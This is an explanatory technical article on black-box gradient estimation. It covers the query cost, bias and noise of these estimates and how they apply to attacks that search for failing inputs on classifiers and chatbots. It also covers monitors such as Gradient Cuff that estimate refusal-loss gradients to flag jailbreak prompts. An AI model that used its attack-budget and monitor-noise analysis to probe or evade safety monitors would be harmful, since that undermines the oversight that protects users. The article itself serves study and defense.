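# Query cost and variance of black-box gradient estimates in model safety monitoring

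## What is a black-box gradient estimate, and who uses one?

A black-box gradient estimate approximates how a function changes around a point using only the function's values there and nearby, without its formula or access to its inner workings. It is also called a zeroth-order gradient estimate, because a function's value counts as zeroth-order information and its slope as first-order. In AI safety, the function usually measures a trained model's response to an input, such as an image classifier's confidence in its label or the probability that a chatbot refuses a request. Attackers use these estimates to search for inputs on which a model fails, and some defenses use them to flag suspicious prompts. In both cases, getting each function value requires querying the model, and the resulting estimate has some error.

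### Reading a slope from function values

The gradient of a function of several variables is the list of its slopes, one for each variable. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest, and its length (the norm) is the steepness of that rise. For example, f(x, y) = x² + 3y has a slope of 2x in x and a slope of 3 in y. At the point x = 2, y = 1, its gradient is therefore (4, 3), with length √(16 + 9) = 5.

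Now suppose f is a black box that takes two numbers and returns one. Each use of the box is a query. The obvious approach is to change one variable at a time. With a step of 0.1, f(2.1, 1) = 7.41, which is 0.41 more than f(2, 1), so the estimated slope in x is 0.41 / 0.1 = 4.1. Similarly, f(2, 1.1) = 7.3 gives a slope of 3 in y. The estimate (4.1, 3) takes three queries, including the one at the starting point. The extra 0.1 in the x slope comes from the curvature of x², and a step of 0.01 would shrink it to 0.01. Measuring on both sides of the point removes this error here, since (f(2.1, 1) − f(1.9, 1)) / 0.2 = 4, but the whole estimate then takes four queries.

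Estimating a gradient by changing one variable at a time takes d + 1 queries for d variables, or 2d if each variable is changed in both directions. That is manageable for two variables, but a color image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000.

The alternative is to change every variable at once, at random. A coin toss for each variable decides whether it goes up or down by 0.1, and the method then queries the resulting point and its mirror image on the other side of the start. If both variables go up, the two values are f(2.1, 1.1) = 7.71 and f(1.9, 0.9) = 6.31, so the slope along that direction is 1.40 / 0.2 = 7. The estimate is this slope times the direction (1, 1), or (7, 7). If x goes up and y goes down, the values are 7.11 and 6.91, the slope is 1 and the estimate is (1, −1). The other two outcomes swap the two points and give the same estimates.

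Two queries produce either (7, 7) or (1, −1). Neither is close to the true gradient, (4, 3), but their average equals it. The same holds in 270,000 dimensions. For a smooth function and a small step, an estimate from two queries is right on average but usually far off in any single case.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, write the one-sided form of the two-point estimator as [(f(x + μv) − f(x)) / μ] v, where v is a random direction and the smoothing parameter μ sets the length of the step. They say its present uses include attacks on black-box models, fine-tuning language models on limited memory, and reinforcement learning. Averaging over several random directions gives a steadier estimate, but the number of queries grows with the number of directions, P.

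Bias is the gap between the average of the estimate and the true gradient, such as the 0.1 difference between 4.1 and 4. Variance is the expected squared distance of the estimate from its own average. In the example, (7, 7) and (1, −1) are each a distance of 5 from the average, (4, 3), so the variance is 25. Using more directions reduces the variance but not the bias, which depends on the step size.

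Evaluation noise (σ²) is the variance of a single function value, and it arises when the black box returns different outputs for the same input. When the values are noisy, a shorter step reduces bias but increases variance. If one of the two values is 0.1 too high and the step is 0.1, the difference is divided by 0.2 and the slope is off by 0.5. With a step of 0.01, the divisor is 0.02 and the error is 5, as large as the gradient itself.

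### From dose tests to Gaussian smoothing

Statisticians studied this kind of search long before anyone used it to attack neural networks. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) considered an experimenter who sets a level x, observes a noisy response, and wants to find the level at which the average response equals a target. After trial n, the experimenter changes the level by aₙ × (target − response). The multipliers aₙ shrink roughly like 1/n, which is slow enough for the search to cover any distance and fast enough for the noise to cancel. Robbins and Monro proved that, under fairly strict conditions, the level converges to the one the experimenter wants.

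Robbins and Monro discuss a case close to the problem of a chatbot's refusals. The experimenter learns only whether there was a response, as in biological tests of a dose, and looks for the dose at which a given share of subjects respond. Robbins and Monro also allowed the experimenter to take several observations at each level and average them before moving to the next. Modern methods do the same when they average N samples per point.

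In 1952, Kiefer and Wolfowitz went from finding a target level to finding a maximum, for a function f of one variable. Their rule, in the notation of *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, moves the current point Xₙ by aₙ × (f̃(Xₙ + cₙ) − f̃(Xₙ − cₙ)) / cₙ, where f̃ is a noisy observation of f and cₙ is the length of the probe. According to Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, the error after k steps shrinks at best like k^(−1/2) when noisy observations of the gradient are available, and generally like k^(−1/3) when only function values are. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps with only function values, compared with 100 times as many with gradient observations.

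When there are many variables, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz method probes them one at a time. Spall's alternative is simultaneous perturbation, the coin-tossing scheme above, which he analyzed in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992). His 1998 overview compares the two methods on 412 variables, the weights of a small neural network that controls a simulated wastewater plant. Each step took 824 evaluations with one-at-a-time probing and 2 with simultaneous perturbation. After the first few steps the two methods reached very similar accuracy, but over the 80-step run one-at-a-time probing used 65,920 evaluations and simultaneous perturbation used 160.

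Spall says that one random change of all the variables is as informative "for optimization" as a full set of changes to one variable at a time, and he stresses the qualifier. A search takes many steps, and errors in earlier steps tend to be offset by errors in later ones. Somebody who wants the gradient at one point, once, has no later steps to offset the error, so they must use more queries at that point to get an accurate estimate.

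Gradient-free methods were nearly abandoned for a few decades. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, attributes this to automatic differentiation, a technique from the early 1980s that turns a program for a function into a program for its full gradient, which needs at most four times as much computation. He argues that gradient-free methods are still useful because some software returns only function values and is too expensive to rewrite, and because automatic differentiation needs memory that is not always available.

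The paper also supplied theory that earlier random methods had lacked. It replaces f(x) with a blurred version, f_μ(x), the average of f over a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points around x with a width set by μ. The blurred function has a gradient even where f has a kink, and two-point estimates with Gaussian directions are unbiased estimates of that gradient. Their bias with respect to the gradient of f comes only from the blurring.

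Nesterov proved that searches of this kind usually need at most d times as many steps as searches with the true gradient, and Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the result in a journal under the same title. This is consistent with Spall's 412-fold saving because the two results use different baselines. Spall's saving is relative to one-at-a-time probing over a long run, while Nesterov's bound is a worst-case guarantee relative to an exact gradient. In that worst case, taking d times as many steps at two queries each requires about as many queries as one-at-a-time probing, so there is no saving.

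### What a query returns

All of this assumes that the box returns a number, which not every service does. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines score-based access as access where each query returns the model's probabilities for the possible labels. Under label-only access, which the paper calls decision-based, a query returns only the top label. Some services fall in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google's image-labeling service at the time, which returned scores for only some of the top labels, and those scores did not add up to one.

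The two-point estimator can use scores directly, but not labels, because a small step almost never changes the label, and the difference between the two values is then zero. An attacker who sees only labels has to average them over many slightly altered copies of the input to get a score that varies gradually, which takes many more queries. When Ilyas and colleagues tried to make an image classifier output a particular wrong label in 2018, the median attack used 11,550 queries with probabilities and 2.7 million with labels only. The success rates were 99.2% and 90%, respectively.

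Researchers have disagreed about which setting to focus on. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that label-only attacks matter far more in practice because real applications rarely reveal scores. Javeri and colleagues focus on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger and harder to defend against.

Chatbots add a complication because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. This probability can't be queried directly, so the natural estimate is the share of non-refusals among N responses. If the true probability is one half and N is 10, the number of non-refusals will be between 3 and 7 about nine times in ten.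 This range is wide when the goal is to measure a small difference between two such shares.

Measurements suggest that the noise is common but uneven across prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each prompt ran 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature is the setting that controls how random the word choice is). A judge classified each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict every time. The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. About 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. This matches the general behavior of yes-or-no draws,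 whose variance is highest at a probability of one half and falls to zero at probabilities of zero and one. The study did not test much larger models, so it does not show whether their responses vary as often.

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so the randomness should disappear. Larsen still saw 5% to 12% of prompts change verdict across seeds, though some of that came from the judge rather than the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains part of this. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This can change the sums slightly, which can change which word the model picks. Software that prevents this now exists, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes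 a version for a widely used serving system.

Deterministic outputs remove noise, but they also make a gradient harder to estimate. With temperature 0 and a fully repeatable server, a prompt's refusal loss is either 0 or 1, and repeat queries add no information. The loss function then consists of flat regions separated by sudden jumps, which is the same problem as in the label-only case. Random sampling makes each value noisy, but it also gives the refusal rate a usable slope.

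### A direction or a number

The usual attack estimates the gradient to find a direction that lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats. Individual estimates can be poor as long as the steps lead the right way on average. Spall's errors cancel in this situation, which is why attacks can work with far fewer than d queries per step.

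A monitor may need only the size of the gradient. Gradient Cuff, for example, compares the norm of the estimated gradient with a threshold and does not use its direction. Hu and colleagues run the model themselves, but they still estimate the gradient because the refusal loss depends on sampled text and a yes-or-no check for refusal phrases, and automatic differentiation does not work through either step.

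In principle, the gradient's length is much easier to estimate than the gradient itself. The slopes along the two random directions in the example were 7 and 1. The average of their squares is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25, which is the square of the gradient's true length, and we can compute it without assembling a vector. With Gaussian directions, small steps and exact values, the slope along a random direction follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the gradient's length, whatever the dimension d. Estimating the length therefore means estimating a standard deviation from P draws, and the P needed for a given relative accuracy does not grow with d.

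Noise reduces this advantage because it also widens the spread. The excess does not average away, since squares are never negative, so a flat function with noisy values looks steep unless the monitor corrects for the noise.

The two also face different limits on queries. An attacker queries somebody else's service, which charges for calls and often limits their rate. Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image filter that charged more than $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that rate, their median attack using the model's output probabilities would have cost about $28, and their median label-only attack about $6,500. The attacker also has to wait for each step to finish, because the next one starts from its result.

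For a monitor, a query is an extra pass through its own model, often to generate a whole response. A check in the style of Gradient Cuff takes up to N × (P + 1) queries, where N is the number of samples per point and P is the number of directions. With 10 of each, that is up to 110 responses. The monitor can run these in parallel because all the points are known in advance, but it has to run them for every request it checks, and nearly all of those requests come from people who are not attacking anything.

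## How accurate is one estimate?

With Gaussian directions, the bias, the variance and the effect of noise each have a simple formula. Together, these formulas give the accuracy of an estimate for a given number of queries.

### The average of the estimate

The averaged two-point estimator with P random directions is

g = (1/P) × Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

where the sum runs from i = 1 to P and each direction uᵢ is a list of d independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It takes P + 1 queries, because all the directions share the value f(x).

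On average, g equals the gradient of the blurred function f_μ. The value f_μ(x) is an average of f(y) over points y around x, weighted by the cloud. Moving x changes the weights but not the values f(y), so the gradient of f_μ comes entirely from the gradient of the weights. For a Gaussian cloud of width μ, the gradient of the weight at y is the weight times (y − x)/μ². Since y = x + μu, this factor equals u/μ, so the gradient of f_μ is the average of f(x + μu) u/μ.

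Subtracting f(x) leaves this average unchanged because u averages to zero. Without the subtraction, though, the variance explodes as μ shrinks, as Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. For example, if f(x) is 1 and μ is 0.01, every direction enters the sum with a weight near 100, whatever the slope.

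### Bias and the length of the step

The gradient of f_μ at x is also the average of the gradient of f over the cloud. Suppose the gradients of f at any two points a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. The bias is then at most L times the average distance from x to a point in the cloud. A Gaussian direction in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so the average distance is about μ√d and the bias is at most μL√d.

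Berahas and colleagues give this bound. Nesterov's earlier bound, μL(d + 3)^(3/2)/2, is looser. With d = 4,096, the factor multiplying μL is 64 in the newer bound and about 131,000 in the older one, so anyone using the older bound would choose a step about 2,000 times shorter than necessary.

A central difference uses f(x − μu) in place of f(x) and divides by 2μ, for 2P queries in all. In the earlier one-variable-at-a-time example this removed the error from curvature, but with random directions it has a different benefit and leaves the bias unchanged. Nesterov showed that the one-sided and central estimators have the same average, because u and −u are equally likely.

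For the function x² + 3y from the first section, curvature makes the individual estimates slightly more scattered without shifting their average. With one-sided differences and a step of 0.1, the four coin-toss outcomes give the estimates (7.1, 7.1), (6.9, 6.9), (1.1, −1.1) and (0.9, −0.9), which average to exactly (4, 3), the true gradient.

If the curvature changes at a rate of at most M, the bias bound for both versions improves to dMμ². Halving the step μ then cuts the bound to a quarter of its value instead of half.

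Central differences reduce the variance. A one-sided slope contains an extra term equal to μ/2 times the curvature along the direction. In the worst case, where f curves upward with curvature L in every direction, this term adds roughly L²μ²d³/(4P) to the variance. With d = 4,096 and P = 10, that is about 400,000 times the square of the bias bound. A central difference cancels the term if the curvature is nearly the same on both sides of x. Without that assumption, the guarantee is weaker. *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) bounds the average squared length of a central-difference estimate using only L, and its bound still contains a term of order L²μ²d³ in the notation used here.

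Curvature can be very large in practice. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports curvatures of up to about 10⁸ in the loss of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, measured along 8,000 random directions in the model's weights. With the paper's step of 10⁻⁴, a curvature of 10⁸ would add 5,000 to a one-sided slope and nothing to a central one.

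### Variance from the choice of directions

For a short enough step μ, f is nearly linear, so f(x + μu) − f(x) is about μ times the slope along u. Each direction u then contributes about that slope times u to the estimate.

Let G be the length of the true gradient, and turn the axes so that the first one points along it. The slope along u is then Gu₁, and the squared length of the contribution is G²u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). For a standard bell curve, u₁⁴ averages 3, and each of the d − 1 products u₁²uⱼ² averages 1. The total is (d + 2)G². Subtracting G², the squared length of the average, leaves (d + 1)G² for one direction. Averaging P independent directions divides this by P:

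variance = (d + 1)G²/P

A 64 by 64 grayscale image has d = 4,096 pixels. With P = 10, the variance is about 410 times the squared length of the gradient, G², so the typical error is about 20 times as long as the gradient itself. By this measure the estimate is worse than always returning zero, which would give a squared error of G².

The estimate still points slightly towards the gradient, and a search can use that. The cosine of the angle between the two measures how well they align, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they point the same way. The part of the estimate along the gradient has length about G, and the whole estimate has length about G√(1 + d/P), so the cosine is about √(P/(P + d)). Here that is 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. Raising it to 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, takes P = d/3 directions, or about 1,365.

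If the directions are perpendicular to each other, none of them repeats what another has measured. If their overall orientation is also random, the cosine is about √(P/d). The table compares the two schemes for d = 4,096.

| Directions (P) | Variance / G², independent directions | Cosine, independent directions | Cosine, perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 41 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
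| 1,365 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 17,500 | 0.23 | 0.90 | not possible |

With few directions the two schemes are equally good, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For accurate estimates, independent random directions are a poor choice. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 17,500 of them, while changing one pixel at a time gives a nearly exact gradient with 4,097 queries if the values are free of noise. Berahas and colleagues also found no advantage in random directions over one-at-a-time differences for standard optimization methods that need a guarantee, at every step, that the error is below a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. The number of random directions needed for that guarantee grows at least in proportion to d.

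Papers on these methods often describe their query cost as independent of the dimension. Chaubard and colleagues say this of the two evaluations in simultaneous perturbation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, say it of their attack on a model that reads text from images. This is true of the cost of a step, which is 2P queries for central differences however many pixels the image has. It isn't true of the step's accuracy. With 10 directions, going from 4,096 coordinates to the 270,000 of a 300 by 300 color image lowers the cosine from 0.05 to 0.006, and restoring it takes about 660 directions. (Whether a search made of less accurate steps needs more of them is a question about the whole search.)

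Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the way to limit the variance is to perturb only within a subspace of r dimensions, where r is much smaller than d. The variance then grows with r rather than d. But the estimate can recover only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, so the result depends on the choice of subspace.

If r = 100, d = 4,096 and P = 10, the cosine within the subspace is about √(10/110), or 0.30. But a subspace picked without knowledge of the gradient contains only about 100/4,096 of the gradient's squared length, which multiplies the cosine by 0.16 and brings it down to 0.05, the same as before. If the subspace held half of the squared length, the cosine would be 0.21, over four times as high. A low-dimensional subspace therefore helps only if it is chosen using knowledge of where the gradient is likely to lie.

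Such knowledge exists in some settings. In *An Educated Guess*, Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights of small image classifiers mainly in directions that would change each layer's output for its current inputs. Their estimates were much closer to the exact gradient than the number of weights would suggest. But their method reads each layer's inputs during the forward pass, so it would suit someone who runs the model better than someone who queries it from outside.

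### Noise and the choice of step

Now suppose that every function value carries an independent random error with variance σ². The difference between two values then has a noise variance of 2σ², and dividing by μ turns this into 2σ²/μ². The result multiplies a direction whose squared length averages d. With P directions, the noise adds

2dσ²/(Pμ²)

to the variance. Sharing one noisy f(x) among all the directions doesn't change this total. The shared error multiplies the average of the directions, and the squared length of that average is itself only about d/P.

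Central differences divide by 2μ, so their noise term, dσ²/(2Pμ²), is a quarter as large, but they need about twice as many queries. With a fixed number of queries, they halve the noise term but sample half as many directions, which doubles the (d + 1)G²/P term. They are therefore better when noise or curvature dominates. Hübotter and colleagues use one-sided differences because these explore twice as many directions for the same computation.

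The two variance terms are about equal when σ = μG/√2, regardless of the dimension. Since μG is the typical change in f over one step, the noise in a single value has to be smaller than that change.

This condition is hard to meet for a chatbot. Suppose a prompt has a refusal loss near one half, and a typical step changes it by 0.01. The share of non-refusals among 10 responses has a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025, so the noise term is 2 × 0.025/0.01² = 500 times the variance from the choice of directions. Making the two equal would take 5,000 responses per point. Lengthening the step helps much more than adding responses. A step 10 times as long cuts the noise term by a factor of 100, provided the function stays roughly linear over that distance.

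A longer step also increases the bias, so there is a best length in between. For one-sided differences, the squared bias bound and the noise term add up to

L²μ²d + 2dσ²/(Pμ²)

As μ shrinks, the bias term falls in proportion to μ² and the noise term rises in proportion to 1/μ². The sum is smallest where they are equal, at μ⁴ = 2σ²/(PL²), or

μ = (2/P)^(1/4) × √(σ/L)

This step length doesn't depend on the dimension either, because both terms are proportional to d. At this step length, the combined squared error is 2√2 × Ldσ/√P. Averaging 16 times as many samples per point divides σ by 4 but only halves the error, whereas ordinary averaging would cut it to a quarter. The difference arises because the best step length also shrinks, which offsets some of the noise reduction.

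With central differences and the bias bound dMμ² for smoother functions, the same calculation gives μ = (σ/(2M√(Pd)))^(1/3). The error from bias and noise then falls as P^(−1/3), compared with P^(−1/4) for one-sided differences. Spall gave the same −1/3 exponent for searches with noisy function values, where it also comes from balancing bias against noise.

The one-sided formula leaves out the scatter from curvature, which is larger than the squared bias unless P exceeds about d²/4. In the worst case, where the function curves equally in every direction, balancing the noise against this scatter gives a step of about 1.7 × √(σ/(Ld)), which is shorter than the formula's step by a factor of order √d when P is small. Few functions curve this way, so the best one-sided step usually lies between this value and the formula's. Central differences largely avoid the problem.

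Berahas and colleagues derive step lengths of the same form, but they assume that each function value can be wrong by up to a fixed amount ε and that the errors need not be random. They recommend √(ε/L) for one-sided Gaussian estimates and the cube root of ε/(M√d) for central ones.

Under this assumption, repeating a query may not help, because it may return the same error. The guarantees therefore only cover gradients above a certain length. To keep the error below a fraction θ of the gradient's length, that length must be at least 2√(dLε)/θ for one-at-a-time differences and 6d√(Lε)/θ for Gaussian directions. The second threshold is 192 times the first when d = 4,096. These lengths are sufficient, but an estimate may also work for shorter gradients.

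### Which random directions are best?

Gaussian directions are convenient for theory, but other kinds are common. Hübotter and colleagues give a formula for any direction whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For short steps and exact values, the variance is

(d + μ₄ − 2)G²/P

where μ₄ is the fourth moment, the average of a coordinate's fourth power (it has nothing to do with the step length μ). A distribution that produces occasional large values has a high fourth moment.

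| Kind of direction | Fourth moment | Variance × P/G² | Variance/G² for d = 4,096, P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | d + 1 | 409.7 |
| Uniform in each coordinate | 9/5 | d − 1/5 | 409.6 |
| Random signs | 1 | d − 1 | 409.5 |
| Sphere of radius √d | formula does not apply | d − 1 | 409.5 |
| One random coordinate, scaled by √d | formula does not apply | d − 1 | 409.5 |

The last two rows need a separate argument because the coordinates of their directions are not independent. If every direction has a squared length of exactly d, the average squared length of the estimate is d times the average squared slope, or dG². Subtracting G² leaves (d − 1)G².

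In the two-dimensional example in the first section, random signs gave a variance of 25, and Gaussian directions would have given 75. In 4,096 dimensions, the two variances differ by only 0.05%.

Two methods with equal variance can still behave differently. If the whole gradient lies in one of the 4,096 coordinates, ten randomly chosen coordinates will miss it more than 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero. In the remaining cases, the estimate will be very large. Random signs give a poor estimate every time, but an attacker who takes many small steps would usually prefer them because their estimates are steadier.

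Ma and Huang searched for the distribution of directions with the lowest variance among those that give an unbiased estimate as the step shrinks to zero. They found two families with a variance of (d − 1)G² for one direction. In one family, the directions have a fixed length, as in the last three rows of the table. In the other, which Ma and Huang call directionally aligned perturbations, the length can vary but the slope along the direction always has size G. The squared length of an estimate is the squared slope times the squared length of the direction, so keeping either constant prevents both from being large at once. With Gaussian directions both vary, which accounts for the extra 2G² in their variance.

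Ma and Huang's minimum variance of (d − 1)G² holds only for directions chosen without knowledge of the gradient. Suppose that half of the directions lie exactly along the gradient, with length √2, and the other half are perpendicular to it and scaled to meet Ma and Huang's condition. Each estimate is then either twice the gradient or zero, so the average is correct and the variance is G² in any dimension. Choosing such directions requires already knowing the gradient. When the variance is averaged over all the ways the gradient could point, no distribution of directions gives less than (d − 1)G².

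Aligned perturbations have the same problem. Their advantage is that the part of the estimate along the true gradient is exactly right every time, so all of the error is perpendicular to the gradient. In practice, Ma and Huang use half of the directions to make an ordinary estimate and align the other half with that estimate. With d = 4,096 and P = 10, the first five directions would give an estimate about 88 degrees away from the true gradient, so aligning the other five with it would help little.

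Ma and Huang's synthetic tests used only 16 dimensions and a step of 10⁻⁴, and counted errors only in coordinates where the true gradient was above a small threshold. Perturbations aligned with the exact gradient consistently beat Gaussian and sphere directions. On a quadratic function, the practical version beat them only with more than 32 directions, although 17 queries would have been enough to measure all 16 coordinates. Ma and Huang also report better results when fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with two perturbations per step. The variance argument doesn't explain that gain, because one random perturbation of a billion weights provides almost no information about where the gradient points.

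Mi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fast LLM Fine-Tuning Through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations*, address this by combining alignment with a subspace. Every few steps, they use extra perturbations to roughly estimate the gradient, keep its strongest directions, and perturb only within those until the next update. They report up to 81% fewer training iterations than earlier methods. The approach relies on the important directions changing little between steps, so it is less useful for a single estimate at a new point.

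### Removing the bias

*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) removes the bias without using an infinitely short step. It adds a randomly chosen correction to the ordinary slope at step μ. In one version, the correction uses the change in slope from step μ to μ/2 with probability 1/2, from μ/2 to μ/4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Dividing each change by its probability makes the correction average out to the sum of all the changes, which is the difference between the slope at step μ and the true slope.

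The function x² + 3y provides an easy check because its x slope at x = 2 is 4. The estimate is 4.1 at a step of 0.1, 4.05 at 0.05 and 4.025 at 0.025. The first correction is −0.05/0.5 = −0.1 and the second is −0.025/0.25 = −0.1, so adding either one to 4.1 gives exactly 4. For functions that aren't quadratic, the individual results vary and only their average is exact.

This version takes four evaluations per direction, and Ma and Huang describe others that take three, two or one. The one-evaluation version can have infinite variance. With the best choice of probabilities, the variance of the four-evaluation version is at most (d − 1)G² plus a term of order L²d³μ². So removing the bias does not reduce the main source of error, which is the choice of directions.

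The proofs assume that the function is smooth and its values are noiseless. The method needs noiseless values because it sometimes takes extremely short steps and divides by both the step length and a small probability. If every value had independent noise with the same variance, however small, the variance of the estimate would be infinite. Neither a monitor that samples a chatbot's responses nor an attacker who sees only those responses could use the method in this form.

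In tests with 16 to 4,096 dimensions, the three-evaluation version had a lower average squared error than ordinary estimators with the same number of evaluations. The error generally grew with the dimension for all of them. One of the two test functions was quadratic. The ordinary estimators are also unbiased on that function, because the curvature term cancels between u and −u, so the improvement there must have come from lower variance.

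### What the Qwen3-8B measurement shows

Chaubard and colleagues also found that the signal equaled the noise at about 256 perturbations in a large model. This looks far better than the theoretical number of directions, which grows with the dimension, because they measured a different quantity.

The team used a fixed batch of 128 examples from SST-2, a set of sentences labeled by sentiment. They perturbed the weights of Qwen3-8B, not its input, in 1,000 random-sign directions and measured the loss after a step of 10⁻⁴ each way, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. They then repeatedly drew between 2 and 512 of the 1,000 results and averaged them. The variance of that average was roughly inversely proportional to the number drawn, and it dropped below the square of the overall mean at around 256.

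They averaged the finite difference, which is a single number for each direction. They did not compare an estimated gradient, with its 8 billion entries, to the true one. For random-sign directions and 256 perturbations, the formula gives the full estimate a variance of about 31 million times G² and a cosine of about 0.0002 with the true gradient.

The crossing point may not measure a property of the model. A direction and its opposite are equally likely and have opposite slopes, so the slopes average to zero over all possible directions, however steep the loss is. If the team averaged signed slopes, the mean in their comparison came from the particular 1,000 directions they drew. A crossing at 256 would put that mean less than two standard errors from zero, and another draw could easily have moved the crossing.

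Their measurement of noise from the data is easier to interpret, because the slope along a fixed direction has a definite value. They kept one direction fixed and estimated the slope along it on 200 different batches of each size, from 2 to 256 examples. The noise fell to the level of the typical slope at a batch size of about 128 to 256. Measuring the slope therefore required averaging over more than 100 examples per function value, for one direction in one model.

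Training can succeed with very inaccurate steps. The team fine-tuned OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, to 94.2% accuracy on SST-2 in 80 steps, using 160 perturbations per step and batches of 128. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.0001 between each step and the true gradient.

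## How many queries does theory say an attacker needs?

A search can tolerate poor gradient estimates because their errors partly cancel over many steps, but the number of steps it needs grows with the dimension d. Theorists have worked out how fast this number grows for several kinds of function and query, and in the main cases they have proved that no method can make it grow more slowly. These results describe the hardest functions in a broad class, so a real attack may need far fewer queries.

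### Progress from poor estimates

Suppose an attacker wants to lower f and moves from x to x − γg, where g is the gradient estimate and γ scales the move. If L limits how fast the gradient changes, as in the previous section, the average change in f is at most

−γG² + (L/2)γ²V

where G is the length of the true gradient and V is the average squared length of g. The gain, γG², depends only on the average of g, which is the true gradient when the smoothing parameter μ is small. The possible loss from overshooting depends on the whole length of g, including its error. Because the gain is proportional to γ and the loss to γ², a short enough move lowers f on average, however poor the estimate.

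With exact values and one Gaussian direction, V is (d + 2)G². The best γ is then 1/(L(d + 2)), and f falls by at least G²/(2L(d + 2)) on average. A step along the true gradient with γ = 1/L lowers f by at least G²/(2L). The guaranteed progress per step is therefore d + 2 times smaller with the estimate, or 4,098 times smaller for a 64 by 64 grayscale image.

Over k steps, the moves' components along the gradient add up in proportion to k. The errors point in random directions, so their sum grows only in proportion to √k. If the gradient stays roughly constant, the two sums are equal in size after about d + 1 steps. Taking many tiny steps therefore averages out the errors in the same way as sampling many directions at a single point.

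This also means that averaging more directions per step doesn't save queries. With P directions and central differences, the guaranteed decrease per query is G²/(4L(P + d + 1)), which falls only slightly until P is comparable to d. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found in brief tests that one direction per step was most efficient for training. More directions do save time, because their queries can run in parallel. For d = 4,096, using 100 directions per step instead of one cuts the number of steps by a factor of 98 and raises total queries by only 2%.

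### When the search can stop

The number of queries needed depends on what the search is meant to find. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function is generally intractable, so theorists usually ask for an approximately stationary point, where the gradient's length is at most a target accuracy ε. For convex functions, which have no separate valleys, they often ask for a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. Bounds for the two goals are not directly comparable, because ε limits the slope in the first and the error in the function's value in the second.

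Let Δ be the gap between the starting value and the lowest possible value of f. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers f by at least ε²/(2L(d + 2)) on average, and the total decrease cannot exceed Δ. The search therefore needs at most about 2(d + 2)LΔ/ε² steps, with two queries each. For fixed L and Δ, this bound is of order d/ε², the rate that Nesterov proved.

Noise keeps V large even when the gradient is small. Choosing γ to suit a gradient of length ε gives an upper bound of about 2LΔV/ε⁴ steps, which is proportional to V.

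Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, studied functions that are averages of F(x; ξ) over a random draw ξ, such as a batch of data. Their two-point estimator uses the same draw for both values. V is then of order d(G² + s²), where s² is the variance of the gradient of F from draw to draw, and the search needs order d/ε⁴ queries. (Ghadimi and Lan write this as n/ε², because n is their symbol for the dimension and their ε limits the squared length of the gradient.)

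### Why the factors multiply

For years, researchers did not know whether any method could use fewer than d/ε⁴ queries. Earlier work had proved separate lower bounds of d and 1/ε⁴, but together these only imply that a method needs at least the larger of the two. An algorithm might use d queries to learn which directions are useful, then reuse those directions for the rest of the search. With d = 4,096, ε = 0.1 and all constants ignored, the larger bound is 10,000 queries, while the product is about 41 million.

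Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that the factors must multiply. For the hardest smooth functions, any algorithm needs on the order of d/ε⁴ noisy function values, or d/ε² exact ones. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices, adapts each query to earlier answers and evaluates the same random draw at many points. The result requires d to be large compared with 1/ε², up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

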